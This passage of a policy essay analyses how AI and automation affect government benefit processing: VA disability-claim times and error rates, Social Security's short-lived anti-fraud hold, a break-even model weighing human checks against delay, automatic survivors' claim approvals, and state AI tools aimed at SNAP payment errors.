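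The backlog also affects the average, which VA calculates from the claims it finishes. Finishing many old claims raises the average, and once they are gone, it drops even if VA handles new claims no faster. This effect may explain part of the improvement since 2024.

### How much of the gain comes from AI?

VA has given more than one explanation for its faster claims processing. Its press secretary told Nextgov/FCW that a 61% cut in the backlog over the previous year came from "leadership's focus on workload management" and from overtime. He also described AI as a way to process more claims, but he didn't credit it with the cut. MeriTalk reported that officials credited expanded automation for faster processing and better accuracy. At the April hearing, VA's Margarita Devlin cited the workforce, automation, overtime and the national queue that moves work between offices.

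None of these sources isolates the effect of AI. Doing so would require knowing at least how many claims VA's AI tools had assisted. In March 2026, the Office of Rep. Cohen (2026) published a letter asking VA for that number.

We can roughly estimate the most time that could have been saved by Automated Decision Support, the tool that gathers and summarises evidence. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by student journalists at Arizona State University, reports that the tool was handling up to 50,000 claims a month by April 2026. VA was completing about 250,000 a month, based on the total GovCIO Media & Research reported for the first half of the fiscal year, so the tool handled about one claim in five. Even if it had cut the time for those claims from 141 days to zero, the overall average would have fallen by only about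 28 days, less than half of the actual 60-day drop.

This limit covers only the direct effect. The tool also frees staff to work on other claims, and VA automates other steps, such as requesting private medical records once a veteran has signed a release. But the tool was already handling nearly 300,000 claims a year in 2023, so the January 2025 figure already included much of its benefit. VA plans to apply it to 90% of claims by the end of 2027, which would make the limit much higher.

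Overtime can't explain everything either. VA ended mandatory overtime in July 2024 and brought it back in May 2025, according to *VA Processes Record-Breaking Number of Disability Claims This Year* (2025). Devlin told the House that by April 2026 it was no longer in force across the board. The average has kept falling since. She called overtime useful for temporary surges but unsustainable in the long run. VA now plans to add more than 2,000 claims processors to its 13,000, Keller reports in *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors*. VA probably wouldn't hire on that scale if it expected software to absorb its growing workload.

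VA introduced the tool office by office and condition by condition, so analysts could measure its effect by comparing similar claims that did and didn't pass through it in the same month.

### Faster, but as accurate?

VA reported 93.88% accuracy for October 2026, which it called the highest in three years, against a target of 96%. Both figures count individual conditions. Accuracy by whole claim was 83.31% in the spring. If that rate held all year, about 520,000 of the 3.11 million claims contained an error, though many of those errors would not have changed a payment.

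KSL's report covers breaches of VA's legal duty to help veterans gather evidence, such as deciding a claim without a necessary medical examination. VA counted more than 66,000 such errors in fiscal year 2021, shortly before it introduced the decision-support tool, and over 329,000 in 2026. VA finds these errors only when a veteran asks for a review, so the true number is probably higher. Over the same period, the share of claims that senior reviewers sent back rose from about 23% to 35%.

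VA's press secretary said there was no evidence that the tool causes errors. He attributed the increase to a fourfold rise since 2020 in the number of denials that veterans sent to this kind of review. A fourfold rise in reviews would account for most of a fivefold rise in errors, but it doesn't explain why reviewers now send back a larger *share*. Extra reviews might instead be expected to bring in weaker cases and lower the share. VA didn't address this when the journalists asked.

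That still doesn't show that the software is responsible, because the PACT Act brought in many new and often complicated claims during the same years, and VA's statistics don't separate the software's mistakes from those of staff. Individual cases show only that the software can contribute. In 2025, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the treatment records of a veteran whose asthma claim VA had denied without an examination.

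The average processing time covers only the time up to the first decision, so it doesn't include the time it takes to fix a bad one. Katz reports that the number of pending higher-level reviews has doubled since January 2025. Gallucci told Congress that nothing is gained if a poor decision sends a claim into a cycle of appeals.

He is right about that veteran, but it would take many errors to cancel the time saved across all claims. If correcting a wrong decision takes another 200 days, errors would wipe out an average saving of 60 days only if an extra 30 claims in every 100 needed correction. However, the people who wait the extra 200 days aren't the ones who got their money sooner.

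### Where the days go

Gallucci divides a claim into five phases: establishment, initial processing, evidence gathering, rating, and award processing. VA doesn't publish how long each phase takes, although the VFW has asked it to. In the VFW's experience, VA's own steps are now automated or take days, and nearly all the remaining delay is in gathering evidence. Veterans who send in everything VA needs can get a rating within days. FedScoop reports that 80% of pending claims are in the evidence phase, which fits this account.

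Claim creation therefore accounts for few of the 60 days saved. In April 2024, VA's software was already opening most claims within a day of the mail's arrival, so speeding up this step could save at most a day on those claims. Faster retrieval of medical records or fewer unnecessary examinations could save weeks. VA also told the House that a pilot using technology to fill in medical questionnaires had completed over 1,000 cases more quickly than ordinary examinations.

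Saving staff time doesn't necessarily shorten veterans' waits. Software that drafts a toxic-exposure memo can save a claims processor up to an hour, but veterans wait less only if the processor spends that time on a claim that was waiting for a person rather than for a hospital's records.

For this reason, a check at claim creation delays claims less than it might seem to. Comparing the date of receipt and the list of conditions with the form takes about three minutes, and VA can request medical records while the claim waits for the check. If the records take three weeks to arrive and the check happens on day two, the check doesn't delay the claim. Only steps that are hard to undo, such as sending a veteran to an examination, need to wait for the result.

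A check just before payment adds its full length to the wait, because no other work is happening at the same time. The VFW's *PACT Act Implementation* asks for a qualified employee to review everything AI produces before VA uses it or issues a decision. Applied literally, that would require an employee to review every record request as well as every award, and reviewing the record requests would take far more time than it is worth.

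### Social Security's three-day hold

On 14 April 2025, the Social Security Administration (SSA) introduced an anti-fraud tool to check every claim filed by telephone before payment. Staff had to hold each claim for up to three business days while the software looked for signs of fraud.

Less than four weeks later, in a memo dated 9 May, SSA's deputy commissioner for operations, Stephen Evangelista, asked the commissioner to end the hold. He wrote that it had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25%. Offices were processing fewer retirement claims overall just as new claims hit a record high. None of the claims the tool had flagged had a high probability of fraud. Karangelen (2025), SSA's acting freedom of information officer, released the memo to the legal group Democracy Forward.

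Evangelista proposed refining the algorithm to flag only the most suspicious claims. If the tool flagged a claim after staff had decided it, a specialist unit in Boston would investigate. The memo's decision section is dated 15 May.

In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), four senators who opposed the policy wrote that the tool had identified two claims out of more than 110,000 as potentially fraudulent, and that SSA had scrapped the hold. Those two claims may not have been fraudulent, since Evangelista's memo rules out a high probability of fraud in any flagged case. The senators also wrote that the tool slowed processing by 25%, but the memo describes a 25% drop in the ability to process claims on time. If an office used to finish 80 of every 100 claims on time and now finishes 60, that ability has fallen by 25%, but the average claim may be only a few days slower.

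If staff held all 110,000 claims for the full three days, the hold added 330,000 days of waiting, or 165,000 days for each claim flagged. The hold may have deterred some fraud, and the tool may have missed some, but SSA had no evidence of either that would justify a delay on this scale.

A delay is never fully reversible, even if software only puts a claim on hold. The hold moves no money, and staff can release the claim at any moment. But if a retired person goes a week without their benefits, SSA can't undo that by later paying every dollar.

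### When is a check worth the wait?

A simple model with illustrative numbers helps to compare delays with errors. An agency receives 100,000 claims, and software makes a harmful error in 2% of them, or 2,000. Staff check every claim before the software's output takes effect. They catch 60% of the errors, or 1,200, and the check adds one day to each claim.

The agency has then spent 100,000 days of waiting to stop 1,200 errors, or about 83 days for each error. The check is worthwhile if an uncaught error harms a claimant more than 83 days of delay would. In general:

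break-even harm = days added per claim ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)

| Situation | Error rate | Errors caught | Days added | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 60% | 1 | 83 days |
| More accurate software | 0.5% | 60% | 1 | 333 days |
| Less accurate software | 5% | 60% | 1 | 33 days |
| Hurried reviewers | 2% | 20% | 1 | 250 days |
| A check within hours | 2% | 60% | 0.1 | 8 days |
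| A queue for the check | 2% | 60% | 10 | 833 days |

The delay is the easiest of these numbers to change. At three minutes each, 100,000 checks take 5,000 hours, which is less than a year's work for three full-time reviewers. Almost all of the claimant's one-day wait is time in the queue, so hiring one more reviewer may shorten it more than training the existing ones.

Whether an error is worse than 83 days of delay is easier to judge when both are measured in dollars. The veteran whose application carries the wrong date loses $3,000 for good. A veteran owed $1,000 a month builds up about $2,700 in back pay over an 81-day wait. If checking the application delays that sum by one day and the veteran borrows the same amount at 25% a year, the day costs about $1.85. The lost $3,000 equals about 1,600 such days, far more than 83, so preventing this kind of error is easily worth the delay, but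 preventing a misspelt street name that the claimant can fix by phone is not.

The $1.85 figure is accurate only for someone who can borrow. A person facing eviction on Friday may lose their home because of one extra day, but the model would count only the one-day delay. An agency should therefore let urgent claims proceed without waiting for review, or review them first.

Most people would probably prefer that 83 claimants each wait one more day than that a single claimant wait 83 days. This favours checking even when the harm from an error is somewhat below the break-even point. Reviewers' own mistakes weaken the case for checking. If they wrongly change 0.2% of the 98,000 correct records, they create about 200 new errors, and the break-even harm rises from 83 days to 100.

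### Checking first or sampling later

SSA's proposed alternative was to let claims through and act on the suspicious ones afterwards. In the illustrative model, an agency could do something similar by checking a random 5% of claims after the software has acted. This delays nobody, but staff look at only 100 of the 2,000 errors and catch 60 of those 100.

Sampling works much better when the errors have a common cause. If one faulty rule produces half of them, the sample will contain about 50 examples, and staff will almost certainly notice the pattern. They can then find and correct the other claims that the rule affected.

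| Method | Claims delayed | Errors corrected | Days of waiting per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim first | 100,000 | 1,200 | 83 |
| First check the riskiest 10%, if they contain half the errors | 10,000 | 600 | 17 |
| Sample 5% afterwards, with unrelated errors | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Sample 5% afterwards, with half the errors from one rule | 0 | About 1,030 | 0 |

"Corrected" means something weaker in the last row, where sampling appears nearly as good as checking everything and adds no delay. By the time staff notice the pattern, letters have gone out, payments have started and some claimants may have missed a deadline. Sampling is a good substitute for an earlier check only when staff can still undo the action weeks later. For example, an agency can sample the routing of claims to regional offices, but an official should check a decision to close a claim before it takes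 effect.

Whether to hold every claim for a fraud check depends mostly on how rare fraud is. With two suspicious claims in 110,000, even a perfect tool could not have justified the hold. If one claim in 50 had been fraudulent, SSA would have had a reasonable argument for it.

### Should software approve claims on its own?

VA already lets software approve some survivors' claims and send the rest to staff. This breaks the principle's rule against automated financial actions, but there is a serious case for the practice.

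A bereaved spouse may have lost half the household's income and still have a funeral to pay for. VA has made survivors' claims much faster, but a claim for Survivors Pension, which goes to people with low incomes, still took an average of 73 days in March 2026, down from 173, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Software can grant a straightforward survivors' claim in two days. A rule that makes everybody wait for an official hurts poor families most, because they often can't wait for a careful decision the way rich families can.

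Fixed rules also treat identical cases alike, while the outcome of a manual claim may depend on who reads it. When software grants easy claims, staff have more time for hard ones, such as a survivor's case that a congressman at the April hearing said had taken ten years. Software that can only approve claims or refer them to staff also can't wrongly deny one.

It is also unclear whether people would make fewer mistakes. Payment errors affected an estimated 5% of the automatic grants, and VA's own figures imply that staff get about 6% of conditions wrong in disability claims, although the two rates measure different things.

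The first reply is that wrong approvals hurt survivors too. VA may ask a family to repay an overpayment they have already spent, and a survivor who is approved for too little has no obvious reason to question the approval, especially when the letter explains so little. Consistency also has a drawback, because a faulty rule repeats the same mistake, while two clerks will make different ones.

An agency could promise not to recover money that its own software paid in error. Taxpayers would bear the loss. This would make fast processing safer for survivors, but it wouldn't help those the software underpaid.

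Most of the speed doesn't depend on removing the person. The fair comparison is between software that pays alone and software that prepares everything for an official to confirm the next day. Given the inspector general's estimate of 418 wrong payments among 8,100 grants, and the model's 60% catch rate, a one-day check would stop about 250 wrong payments and add 8,100 days of waiting across all grants, or about 32 days for each wrong payment stopped. The wrong payments were off by an average of $16,000. At 15 minutes a claim, the checks would require little more than one full-time employee.

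This argument fails if the official is too busy. If approvals sit in a queue for 30 days, the waiting rises to about 970 days for each wrong payment stopped, and a survivor could reasonably prefer to risk a software error. An agency that insists on human approval should therefore also commit to a time limit for it.

### Food assistance and the wrong kind of accuracy

US states now have a strong financial reason to put more checks before payment. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) helps about 36 million people buy food. States run the programme, but the federal government used to pay the full cost of the benefits. Under the 2025 tax and spending law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost.

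The SNAP error rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, and most of the errors are honest mistakes. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* puts the national rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 and cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states could have to contribute. Richardson's *USDA* (2026) puts improper payments at $10.1 billion nationally.

Arizona expects to lower its SNAP error rate to 8% and still lose nearly $150 million, according to KJZZ's *DES projects Arizona won’t avoid federal penalties caused by SNAP changes* (2026). If the rate stays at 10.8%, the latest published figure, the loss would be $223 million. The state has already removed hundreds of thousands of people from SNAP, citing the need to reduce errors. It has also asked for another $12.2 million, much of it for call centres and staff, and warned that processing delays are likely without it.

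In November 2026, Marketplace reported that states were spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to find mistakes before benefits go out. Earlier in the year, advocates had told Axios, in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), that there was little evidence of safeguards. The early results, most of them from Blake's article, are thin:

| State | What it bought or built | Reported result |
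|---|---|---|
| Michigan | AI and fixed rules that check a case before approval | 17,500 reviews in three months, $150,000 in potential errors |
| Nevada | Risk scores for existing cases, for about $1 million | $130,000 a month in overpayments found, according to the vendor |
| West Virginia | The same product as Nevada, for nearly $900,000 | None yet, with full operation expected by early 2027 |
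| Florida | A $4 million budget for machine learning | None yet |

Michigan's system found less than $9 in potential errors per review. That could still be worthwhile if a review takes seconds and delays nobody. But Michigan hasn't disclosed how often the system flags a correct case, so outsiders can't calculate how much harm a wrong flag could do before it outweighed the benefit of the reviews. All three states with named systems say caseworkers still make the decisions, and Nevada says its system has not led to wrongful denials or delays.

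Florida's SNAP error rates can't yet show whether the software helps or harms, because the latest figure covers cases only up to May 2026 and the state didn't sign its contract until 11 September. The rise in the unofficial rate from 14.49% to 14.61% therefore doesn't support the suggestion in WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) that Florida's effort backfired.

A bigger problem is that the main error rate omits wrongful denials and delays. Paying a family $400 a month when it should get $300 raises the rate, but wrongly denying that family any benefits doesn't, because the government measures wrongful denials separately. A state can therefore lower its error rate by demanding more documents from everyone, even if some eligible families give up. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* makes the same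 objection, that a programme can be technically "accurate" while failing to reach people who need it.

In the break-even model, the federal penalty charges a state for payment errors but not for the days its residents wait. Checks before payment therefore seem to cost the state almost nothing, and it will do too many. SSA dropped its hold within weeks because the delay showed up in its own processing figures, but a state's federal score could improve even while its software flags thousands of correct SNAP cases.

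States can use AI to reduce errors without holding up cases. Government Executive describes a tool that answers a caseworker's policy questions, such as how a change in income affects benefits, and cites its sources. The tool doesn't flag anyone or delay a case, though a wrong answer could still cause a caseworker to make a mistake. States that prefer to flag cases could at least publish how many flagged cases had no errors and how many days those families waited.
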